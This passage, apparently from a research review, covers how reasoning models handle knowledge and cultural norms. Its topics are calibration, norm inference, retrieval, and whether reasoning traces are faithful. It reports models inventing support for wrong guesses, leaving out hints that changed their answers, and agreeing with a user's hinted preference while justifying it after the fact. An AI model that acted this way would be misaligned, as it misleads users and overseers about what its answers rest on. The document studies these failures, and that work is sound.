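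Most of these changes came from models answering more or fewer questions. Of GPT-OSS-20B's new wrong answers, 95% were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. When Grok-3 mini dropped a wrong answer after more thinking, it switched to "I don't know" 93% of the time and to the right answer only 7%.

Accuracy alone can't show whether reasoning has become confident rationalization, because it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from questions the model left unanswered. Suppose longer thinking leaves a model correct on 20% of all questions but makes it answer 80% of them instead of 40%. The share it gets wrong, which is the share it answers minus the share it gets right, rises from 20% to 60%.

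| | Answered | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short thinking | 40% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Long thinking | 80% | 20% | 60% | 20% |

The model's accuracy score hasn't changed, but it now gives three times as many wrong answers, and the share of its answers that are wrong has risen from 50% to 75%.

A model that has little information but answers most questions will inevitably get many of them wrong. With 1,024 equally likely answers and one bit of stored information, Fano's inequality limits accuracy to (1 + 1)/10 = 20%. A model that answers 80% of such questions must therefore get at least 60% of all the questions wrong. Zhao and colleagues observed that longer thinking makes some models more willing to answer, but they did not explain why, and Fano's inequality doesn't either.

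A little thinking often reduces errors compared with none. GPT-5 mini got 82% of SimpleQA questions wrong with almost no thinking and 41% at low effort, mainly because it declined over a third of the questions instead of almost none. A short trace apparently helped it identify questions it couldn't answer, but with a longer trace it declined less often. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which declined some questions for lack of information when limited to 1,024 thinking tokens but invented reasons to answer them when the limit was 64,000.

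Zhao and colleagues also recorded where GPT-OSS-20B's wrong final answers first appeared. On SimpleQA, they appeared on average 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. The high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more words than at low effort. The amount of text after the guess clearly grew, and the wrong answer kept returning in it, often with new invented details. This resembles confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Zhao and colleagues examined this pattern closely only in this model.

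Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested for the same bias in three small models. They measured how strongly each model favoured each possible answer before it reasoned. When a model strongly favoured one answer, its reasoning was shorter, dealt mostly with that answer and usually ended with it. If the favoured answer was wrong, reasoning rarely corrected it.

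Some of this behaviour is sensible, since a well-grounded answer needs little reconsidering. The detailed results come from one model on general common-sense questions. On SocialIQA, a test of common sense about social situations, reasoning raised the three models' scores by 0.2, 6.7 and 10.1 points, so the bias didn't cancel out the benefit of reasoning.

There is also too little evidence to conclude that better reasoning makes models less truthful. Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources on this question and found no well-matched comparison in which a change improved a model's reasoning but made it less reliable about facts.

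### Does the same thing happen with norms?

Almost all of this evidence comes from factual questions with many possible answers. On yes/no questions about manners, a blind guess is much more likely to be right. Suppose the model in the table above faced such questions and guessed at random on the extra 40%. Its right answers would rise from 20% to 40% of all questions, and its wrong answers would also rise by 20 percentage points. If a test reported only accuracy, the model would appear to have improved greatly, although it had learned nothing and was giving twice as much bad advice.

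Ye and colleagues checked the cultural facts that small Qwen3 models recalled in their reasoning traces and found that only about half were true. They didn't report whether the false ones came before or after the model had settled on an answer, so many may have been ordinary errors of recall rather than rationalizations. Nobody seems to have followed an invented custom through a trace, as Zhao and colleagues did with the year 2005.

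*The Culture Within* tested three models with prompts that contradicted a country's real norm, for example by stating that Indonesians open presents as soon as they receive them. The models restated the false norm as a fact in 58% to 85% of their replies. When they gave wrong advice, they expressed any doubt only 5% to 14% of the time.

The models' advice was also largely settled before they wrote any of it. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state just before the first word of the reply. Given one reply that would follow the false norm and one that would resist it, the classifier told them apart 79% to 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reply's account of local custom therefore mostly came after the choice it seemed to explain. But the false norm came from the prompt, not the models, and these were replies rather than reasoning traces.

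A model can also judge a behaviour correctly but leave the relevant norm out of its explanation. If it tells the passenger to insist on paying because that is fair to the driver, the advice is good but the explanation omits taarof. *CURE* measured such omissions by having ten models explain their verdicts on NormAd's stories in two to four sentences. GPT-5 scored how much of the governing norm each explanation covered, from 0 to 1, and every model averaged between about 0.40 and 0.55. Even when models could classify the behaviour correctly, their explanations often left out essential parts of the norm. In a similar test on norms of particular ethnic, religious or regional groups, the models scored 0.39 to 0.58 for how well their explanations reflected the group.

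These omissions could mean that the models were rationalizing, but there are simpler possible reasons. A few sentences leave little room for detail, and the averages apparently include explanations of wrong verdicts. On most of the four tests in *CURE*, models got fewer verdicts right overall when they had to explain them, although they got more right on NormAd's stories. When rare types of verdict counted as much as common ones, requiring explanations raised the average score from 0.67 to 0.74. *CURE* also scored verdicts differently depending on whether models had to explain them, so it isn't clear whether having to justify a verdict made it better or worse.

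### Do models know when they are guessing?

Rationalization would do less harm if models reported low confidence when they lacked the relevant knowledge. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 1,064 questions about local culture that native speakers wrote in 11 languages from local sources. Of these, 186 were about social norms and customs. Each question has a single short answer, so the test measures knowledge of customs rather than tact.

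Most of the models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when their stated confidence was above 90%. The researchers summarised this with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bands, weighted by the number of answers in each band. They single out GPT-5.2 as reasonably calibrated, but its average gap was 34 points, compared with 68 for Qwen3-Next.

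Models probably look more overconfident on this test than they are in everyday use, because the researchers first tried the questions on three models and often revised or replaced the ones those models usually got right. They also didn't compare how confident models said they were with thinking on versus off, so the results don't show whether reasoning inflates stated confidence.

The models also differed greatly in how often they declined to answer. The table shows five of the 21.

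| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 29.6% | 2.6% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 43.2% | 1.7% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.4% | 48.0% | 1.6% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 34.1% | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 21.7% | 38.8% | 64.5% |

Out of every 100 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 declined to answer 21 more than Opus 4.6 did. It gave about 12 fewer wrong answers and 9 fewer right ones. If the two models know about the same amount, roughly four in ten of the extra refusals replaced a right answer. The extra refusals may still be worthwhile when a mistake would be serious and asking someone is easy, as it usually is for a passenger who can ask an Iranian friend before the ride.

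Users may get even less warning of wrong answers outside English. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 11% of GPT-4o's confidently worded answers in English were wrong, compared with 18% in Mandarin. Newer models may do better.

Confidence is also harder to interpret for norms than for facts. If a model gives 90% for "the passenger should insist on paying", the number might be its certainty about the custom or its estimate of how many Iranians would agree. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), a study of cultural values, makes this distinction and concludes that a model's confidence on such questions measures its own certainty, not how far people agree. Its confidence could therefore be high even when Iranians are divided about a custom.

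### Does the trace show what the answer rests on?

A user can spot a rationalization by reading the trace only if the trace is faithful. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines a faithful trace as one that reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer.

Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the hint makes the model switch to B, a faithful reasoning trace should mention it. Using this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer.

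In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models the same kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning traces in 40% to 90% of the cases where it had changed their answer. The average was 54% when the hint was the user's opinion. These figures are rough because it's often debatable whether a trace acknowledges a hint. Three methods of deciding this, used on the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance.

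People who ask for advice about manners often hint at the answer they want. A passenger who writes "I assume I can just accept?" has shown that she would like to accept. The model may then recommend accepting and justify it with a paragraph about Persian hospitality, without mentioning that it was agreeing with her.

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for rationalization without planting any hints. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, with each question in a separate conversation. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. It usually answered no to both. Its reason for the first answer was that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, which is correct. Its reason for the second was that places on different continents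 aren't meaningfully south of one another.

A systematic contradiction of this kind appeared in 13% of the pairs for GPT-4o mini, an older, non-reasoning model, but in only 0.37% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning with a short thinking limit. Arcuschin and colleagues think the models are more likely to be rationalizing than recalling different facts when the wording changes, partly because some of the bias towards yes or no was detectable inside the models before the reasoning began.

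Developers typically train reasoning models by rewarding traces that lead to right answers, without requiring the traces to be valid derivations, according to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026). This gives some reason to expect unfaithful traces. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies which found that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform well. This is more reassuring for a long calculation than for manners, because a model can usually reply to a taxi driver without writing a trace.

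An unfaithful trace can still accompany a right answer. The nurses who recognised infected babies couldn't at first explain how, but their judgement was still valuable. Similarly, a model playing a passenger might correctly insist on paying because it has encoded taarof, even if its trace is only about drivers' wages. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) adds that reasoning can come after the conclusion and still be faithful.

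A model's reasons matter more if the user wants to check its advice or apply it elsewhere. GPT-4o rightly insisted on paying for dinner, but explained that men are expected to pay. A woman who learned the custom from that explanation would wrongly let her host pay.

### Signs that could tell the two apart

Asking the opposite question is one of the better-supported checks for rationalization. In the taxi case, a user could ask whether the passenger should insist on paying, then ask in a new conversation whether she may accept the free ride. If the model says yes to both and changes its argument to fit, at least one of the arguments is probably a rationalization. When Arcuschin and colleagues collected many more answers from the eight most consistent models, an average of 76% of the contradictory pairs still met their criteria. However, their evidence concerns questions of fact. The check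 would also miss a firm false belief about taxis, because the model would answer both questions consistently.

Researchers can also test a trace by altering it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes cutting the trace off after each sentence and asking for the answer. If the answer is already fixed after the first sentence, the rest of the trace probably didn't produce it. Removing the sentence about Iranian courtesy and checking whether the reply changes would work similarly. These tests give good evidence of whether the reasoning affected the answer, but not of whether the reasoning was sound. GPT-OSS-20B might well pass them, because its long trace seems to have turned "I don't know" into 2005. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines post-hoc reasoning as steps a model constructs to justify a predetermined answer, but 2005 was only a tentative guess until the model invented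 support for it.

Catching that kind of error requires checking the claims themselves. Gekhman and colleagues found that traces with false facts led to wrong answers more often, even for the same question. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026), even the most faithful of the publicly released models tested invented about one claim in seven when reasoning about molecules. A claim that drivers in Tehran take offence is harder to verify than a claim about a molecule.

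Asking the same question several times helps somewhat. Zhao and colleagues had five models answer up to 15 times and took the most common response. Wrong answers fell in all five, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini, mostly because the most common response became "I don't know". But a model can repeat the same mistake every time. In the chemistry study, some models invented far more than others, yet a measure of how much their repeated answers disagreed hardly varied between models.

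The length and tone of a reasoning trace are poor guides to whether it is a rationalization. Yanda Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful traces were longer, but Arcuschin and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and rationalization. Stated confidence is little better, at least on cultural questions, since the models in *MSQA* often gave wrong answers with more than 90% confidence.

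It may be more useful to look at where a trace's premises come from. The passenger can judge for herself whether drivers live on their fares. But if the model writes three times that it recalls Iranians being offended by a refusal, she still has only one unsupported claim. This follows from the way GPT-OSS-20B arrived at 2005, but nobody seems to have tested whether the source of a trace's premises predicts bad advice about manners.

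## What changes when the missing norm is stated, looked up or observed?

A model that lacks a norm needs evidence about the group. Someone can state the norm, or the model can look it up, ask about it, or observe how people behave. Each of these still requires some reasoning. A passenger who has read about taarof has to connect it to the driver's offer, and one who only watches other passengers has to work out which parts of their behaviour matter.

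### When someone states the norm

*Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tests models on requests that are ambiguous to anyone who doesn't know the relevant norm. In one scene, a robot is helping someone cook, and the person says, "hand me the spatula". There are three spatulas: a clean one on the counter, a dirty one on the counter and a dirty one in the sink. Cooks should use clean tools, so the person presumably wants the clean one. If they were cleaning up, the same words would probably refer to a dirty one.

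The test, SNIC, has 9,000 such scenes, which a program generated by varying the objects and settings in 51 handwritten ones. They cover seven norms and two conflicts, such as whether to deal with a hazard before a dirty item. The researchers first gave each model only a description of the scene. They then added a formal version, written in the programming language Prolog, that lists every object and its properties. Finally, they added a list of all the norms.

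| Model | Description only | With formal version | With formal version and norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.6% | 51.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 44.8% | 45.1% | 80.4% |
| Granite-3 2B | 27.5% | 46.7% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3 3B | 33.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% |

Across all 12 models, adding the norms to the formal version raised average accuracy from about 44% to 71%. GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, but it could pick the right norm from the list and apply it almost every time. The smaller models gained less. Granite-3 2B improved by 33 points in total, but 19 of those points came from the formal version, before it had seen any norms. Llama-3 3B did worse with the formal version, and the norms didn't fully make up for that.

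The scores without the norms may understate the models' knowledge. The researchers kept only the handwritten scenes in which the intended object received the most votes from human participants or tied for the most. Participants could choose several objects, and even in these scenes only 31% to 65% of answers, depending on the category, named the intended object alone. A list of norms therefore also shows how the researchers wanted the model to read an ambiguous request.

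SNIC included no reasoning models, but a score of 99.6% leaves almost no room for reasoning to improve it. Similarly, writing a rationale added almost nothing on NormAd's yes-or-no questions once models had the rule. Reasoning has more room to help when several norms apply at once, as in *CultureForest*, where models still made mistakes when given all three norms.

### Looking it up

Users rarely state the norm, so developers have tried letting models look it up. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) tested small models with and without a database of cultural facts. One of them, Gemini 1.5 Flash, could also search the web.

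Search gave Gemini its best results on both tests of cultural knowledge. When asked for the most popular sports team in Ethiopia, Gemini chose Real Madrid from memory, but with search it correctly chose the option "coffee", which refers to the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club. Search raised its accuracy on questions about Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%.

The database was less reliable because it often returned text about the right country but the wrong situation, or the reverse, which could lead a model to a wrong answer. A passenger who looked up Iranian manners and found only the rule for tea would have the same problem.

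But search made Gemini do worse on a test of stereotyping. The model had to guess the nationality of someone described only as, for example, "a fighter", and the correct response was to say it was unsure. With search, Gemini chose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often.

The researchers then had Gemini write stories set in ten countries, including Iran, and asked people from each country to rate how culturally informed the stories were. Neither search nor the database made a significant difference to the ratings, partly because Gemini sometimes summarised what it had found instead of telling a story, and the raters marked it down. Still, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues conclude that knowing facts about a culture differs from writing like someone who has lived in it. This resembles Harry Collins's distinction between relational and collective tacit knowledge.

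Reasoning could help a model work out what to look up. More reasoning raised accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus when the model had a search tool. But if a model interprets the driver's offer as simple generosity, nothing prompts it to search.

### Listing the norms before answering

A model can also be made to search its own memory for norms. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. The first reads the user's question and lists up to three norms that may apply, and the second uses the list to answer. In one example, the list led the second model to add clothing suggestions to its advice on sunscreen.

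The first model, Qwen3.5-9B, was trained to state the norm behind a scene. The scenes were based on 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. In some, a person is about to act, and in others the person has already followed or broken the norm. The second model, Qwen3.5-4B, had no extra training.

The table shows how often the second model's replies included at least one claim that matched the reference norm. The questions came from SafeWorld, a test of advice across cultures.

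| What Qwen3.5-4B received before answering | Replies that included the norm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.4% |
| Its own general reasoning about the question | 57.6% |
| Three norms retrieved from the training set | 49% to 51% |
| Norms listed by an untrained copy of itself | 75.4% |
| Norms listed by the trained 9B model | 76.8% |
| Norms listed by Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.3% |

The fourth row is the most informative because the copy that wrote the list had the same parameters as the model that answered. The list therefore added no information, yet it raised the score by 23 points, while general reasoning raised it by only 5. The model evidently had many of these norms encoded but didn't use them unless something directed it to look for norms, so these cases were compute-limited. The private notebook in Andric's negotiations had a similar effect, since it also directed what the model thought about.

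However, this measure rewards replies for mentioning a norm, and a model that has just read a list of norms will naturally mention more of them. The instructions for most of the SafeWorld questions also told the model that a norm had been broken. On CultureBank, a second test, the untrained copy's lists lowered the share of replies including the norm from 81.3% to 69.8%, although the researchers gave a zero whenever they couldn't use the list.

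The special training may not be essential either. Two people scored replies to 50 of the SafeWorld questions. The norm appeared in 73% of replies based on the trained model's lists, 75% of replies based on lists from a 9B model given three examples instead of the training, and 51% of replies written without a list.

Adding reasoning before the list didn't help the untrained 9B model. The share of its replies that included the norm fell from 72.7% to 67.3%. Part of the drop may be due to formatting, since the researchers discarded lists in the wrong format. They also switched off the Qwen models' built-in thinking throughout, so it's unclear whether a reasoning model would list the norms by itself.

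A list can also contain a false norm. Zhang and colleagues warn that this can mislead the second model, which gets no indication of the first model's confidence. *The Culture Within* suggests this danger is real, since the models it tested usually restated a false norm from the prompt as fact.

### Asking the user

A robot that didn't know which spatula to pass could ask. Abrams and colleagues ruled out clarifying questions to test what models could infer from the scene alone. There seems to be little research on whether models ask about norms when they should. This gap matters because asking is one of the few remedies when a model lacks the information it needs.

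A model that asks the user for missing information can learn only what the user knows. A tourist in the taxi can tell it whether the driver is a friend and how often he has refused the money, but not what Iranians expect, which is why she asked the model. An Iranian user could supply both the facts and the norm. The model could also suggest that the tourist ask the driver, though asking whether he means his refusal might embarrass them both.

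The model must also recognise that it needs to ask. A model as overconfident as most of those in *MSQA* would probably give advice without asking.

### Joining a community with a hidden norm

Some norms have never been written down, and the people who follow them may not think to explain them. A newcomer then has to learn by watching and by noticing what goes wrong. Wynn and colleagues call the ability to do this normative competence, and they tested it in a small community of language models that debate exam questions:

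1. Two established members and a newcomer each answer a question and explain their reasoning.
2. Over three further rounds, they read one another's answers and revise their own.
3. The established members all follow a norm that nobody has told the newcomer, such as including a tick symbol in every message or writing "plok" instead of "therefore".
4. If the newcomer's message breaks the norm, the others answer only "No response."

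The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often as the 50 questions go on. It is a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and the other two are GPT-5 nano, so it answers more questions correctly when they share their reasoning, which gives it a good reason to learn the norm. Ten of the 48 norms tested involved invented words. The other 38 were familiar instructions, such as ending with a farewell or writing exactly three paragraphs, but were arbitrary as norms.

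With only a record of the last ten discussions to learn from, the newcomer almost never followed the norm and answered fewer than 30% of the exam questions correctly. A much stronger Claude Sonnet model also mostly failed with memory alone.

The researchers then added a second model that edited the newcomer's messages before it sent them. In the simplest version, they told the editor to make each message consistent with the patterns in earlier conversations. Other versions first inferred the norm and put it into words, sometimes by comparing accepted messages with refused ones or by estimating what each member believed the norm to be. All the versions helped, at least with some editing models.

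The simplest version worked best overall, with messages following the norm about 61% of the time. Results for the version that wrote a description of the norm and then edited messages to match it depended heavily on the editing model, with 63% following the norm for Gemma 4 31B, 12% for GPT-5 nano and 6% for Qwen3 8B. If the description is wrong, every message edited to match it will be wrong too. Reasoning caused a similar problem in the artificial-grammar task, where models did better when they didn't try to state the rules.

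Some failures were in carrying out the norm rather than finding it. Messages followed norms that required adding a symbol or phrase about 61% of the time, but followed norms that required an exact count, such as using the word "true" exactly twice, only 17% of the time.

It's less clear that the newcomer's memory was the problem. The newcomer's instructions encouraged it to debate and to restore contact if others wouldn't engage, but didn't mention that the group might have a norm. The editor's instructions told it to match the group's patterns or infer its norm. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from telling a model what to look for, rather than from a better way of inferring norms.

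### Copying habits along with norms

Because real groups have quirks as well as norms, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. In one community, the norm was to include a lightning symbol, but members also habitually added a star or used the words "side" and "velmish". An editing model treated all four as required in every message. In general, the set-ups that followed the norm most often also copied the most habits. Those designed to pay attention to refusals copied somewhat fewer.

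This strategy is sensible when copying has no downside, because a message with a lightning symbol and an unnecessary star still gets an answer. The researchers therefore limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the members habits that use up many words, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet. The newcomer and its editor were both told about the limit, but exam accuracy and norm-following fell sharply in nearly all set-ups. With Gemma 4 31B as the editor, both measures fell by more than half.

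Children also copy pointless actions, such as tapping a box before opening it. Wynn and colleagues cite research suggesting that children do this because they take the actions to be norms. But in a 2016 experiment by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues, preschoolers copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying had a material cost. The models, by contrast, kept copying even when it put them at a disadvantage.

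This comparison isn't entirely fair to the models. A child can see a demonstrator's face and usually has some idea of what the person is trying to do, while the models had only transcripts. The simplest editor was also told to match the patterns in those transcripts, so it was partly following instructions when it copied a sonnet. Another editor was told not to use special characters, although about a third of the norms required a symbol or emoji. These set-ups did copy indiscriminately, but their copying is weaker evidence that language models in general can't be selective.

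A more recent test, *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that they sometimes can. It placed a newcomer in a simulated public place, such as a café or library, where it had to run an errand and then leave. Each place had an arbitrary norm, such as leaving only by the left door or moving only on even-numbered turns. When anyone broke the norm, a red X appeared on them for one turn.

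The researchers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other characters an unrelated habit that nobody penalised. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. But the test included only norms the model already found easy. The red X also showed exactly who had broken the norm and when, whereas "No response." left the newcomer to guess what it had done wrong. Models may tell norms from habits only when disapproval is this clear, and in a taxi, for example, it often isn't.

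Watching others wasn't enough for models to learn the norm, even with the red X. Their beliefs about it improved most after they broke it themselves, less after someone else broke it, and hardly at all after they saw people follow it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, once believed that nobody should move close to members of another group. It saw other characters do this 173 times without penalty, but kept the belief until its own move got a red X. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, either solely or along with learning from their own mistakes.

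### Local norms in a group chat

*LoSoNA* is closer to ordinary life because its norms concern how friends and colleagues talk. In one group of college friends, for example, people respond to bad news with a practical next step or a question about what went wrong, rather than sympathy. The model reads 20 to 34 messages, two or three of which demonstrate the norm, and then writes the next message. The test includes only scenarios in which a Gemini model broke the norm when it hadn't seen it demonstrated, so a model that replies as it usually would will tend to fail.

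When the prompt mentioned that the group might have a repeated pattern or norm, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 36.8% to 84.2% and Claude Fable 5's from 47.4% to 81.6%. Neither model failed any scenario it had passed without the hint. GPT-5.5 barely improved, from 34.2% to 36.8%. An earlier version of the prompt told models to find similar messages in the chat and imitate the replies, which could bring scores close to 100%.

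So models can imitate the group when told to, but have difficulty recognizing that earlier messages should govern their reply. A model may also recognize the norm and reply sympathetically anyway, in which case it gets the same score as if it had missed the norm. The scores are also approximate. In a sample of 100 replies, the Gemini model used as the judge accepted 29, while a human checker accepted 38. The researchers left each model's thinking at its default setting, so we don't know whether longer thinking could replace the hint.

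### Finding the norm, noticing that it applies, or acting on it

Li and colleagues provide the best evidence on how hard it is to find a norm, because they also ran their test with the norm stated. GPT-5.6 Sol completed its errand without breaking the norm in 44.0% of attempts when it had to infer the norm and in 90.7% when it was told the norm. Stating the norm therefore removed 47 of the 56 percentage points of failure. When models had to infer the norm, Claude Opus 5 did best, at 55.3%. Humans scored 88%, but that figure uses the best human performance on each norm, and an average person would presumably do worse.

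More experience didn't solve the problem. The stronger models' beliefs about the norm improved quickly during the first 50 of 200 steps and then mostly levelled off, although the models kept breaking norms and receiving penalties. Training also helped only modestly, as the best of four methods raised a small Qwen model's score from 0% to 13.7% on norms it hadn't seen.

Models can break norms they probably know, such as using a crosswalk or waiting in a queue. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro a view of a simulated scene and an everyday goal, such as reaching a place across a road. In this example, the models could plan to cross anywhere or use the crosswalk. Across 550 scenes covering 11 kinds of task, their plans achieved the goal 67.4% of the time but followed the norm only 24.7% of the time. The models must have encoded most of these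 norms, since norms like waiting in a queue are so widely written about.

The same models followed the norms more often when the prompt named a broad category, such as traffic rules, and more often still when it stated the rule. Gemini 3 Pro also improved more with a description of the relevant objects in the scene than with five general norms from a database. The researchers conclude that models have more trouble recognising what matters in a scene than getting general knowledge of norms. But the description left the model less to recognise, because a person had already picked out the objects that mattered.

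As the hints became more explicit, models overlooked the norm less often, and conflicts between the norm and the goal made up more of the remaining failures. Acting on a norm can therefore be hard even when a model knows that it applies. For strong models, acting seems to be the easiest of the three steps when there is one clear norm. It seems to be harder when they have to count exactly, satisfy several norms or give up something they were asked to achieve.

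When a model has already encoded a norm, the main difficulty is noticing that it applies. Reasoning can help most with this, provided something directs it towards norms. When a norm is local and arbitrary, the main difficulty is finding out what it is. For example, in an ordinary Tehran taxi, a model that has encoded taarof mainly has to recognise the driver's offer as a case of it. At a taxi rank where the drivers have agreed to drop the ritual, the model would have to discover the new custom, most quickly by asking a driver.
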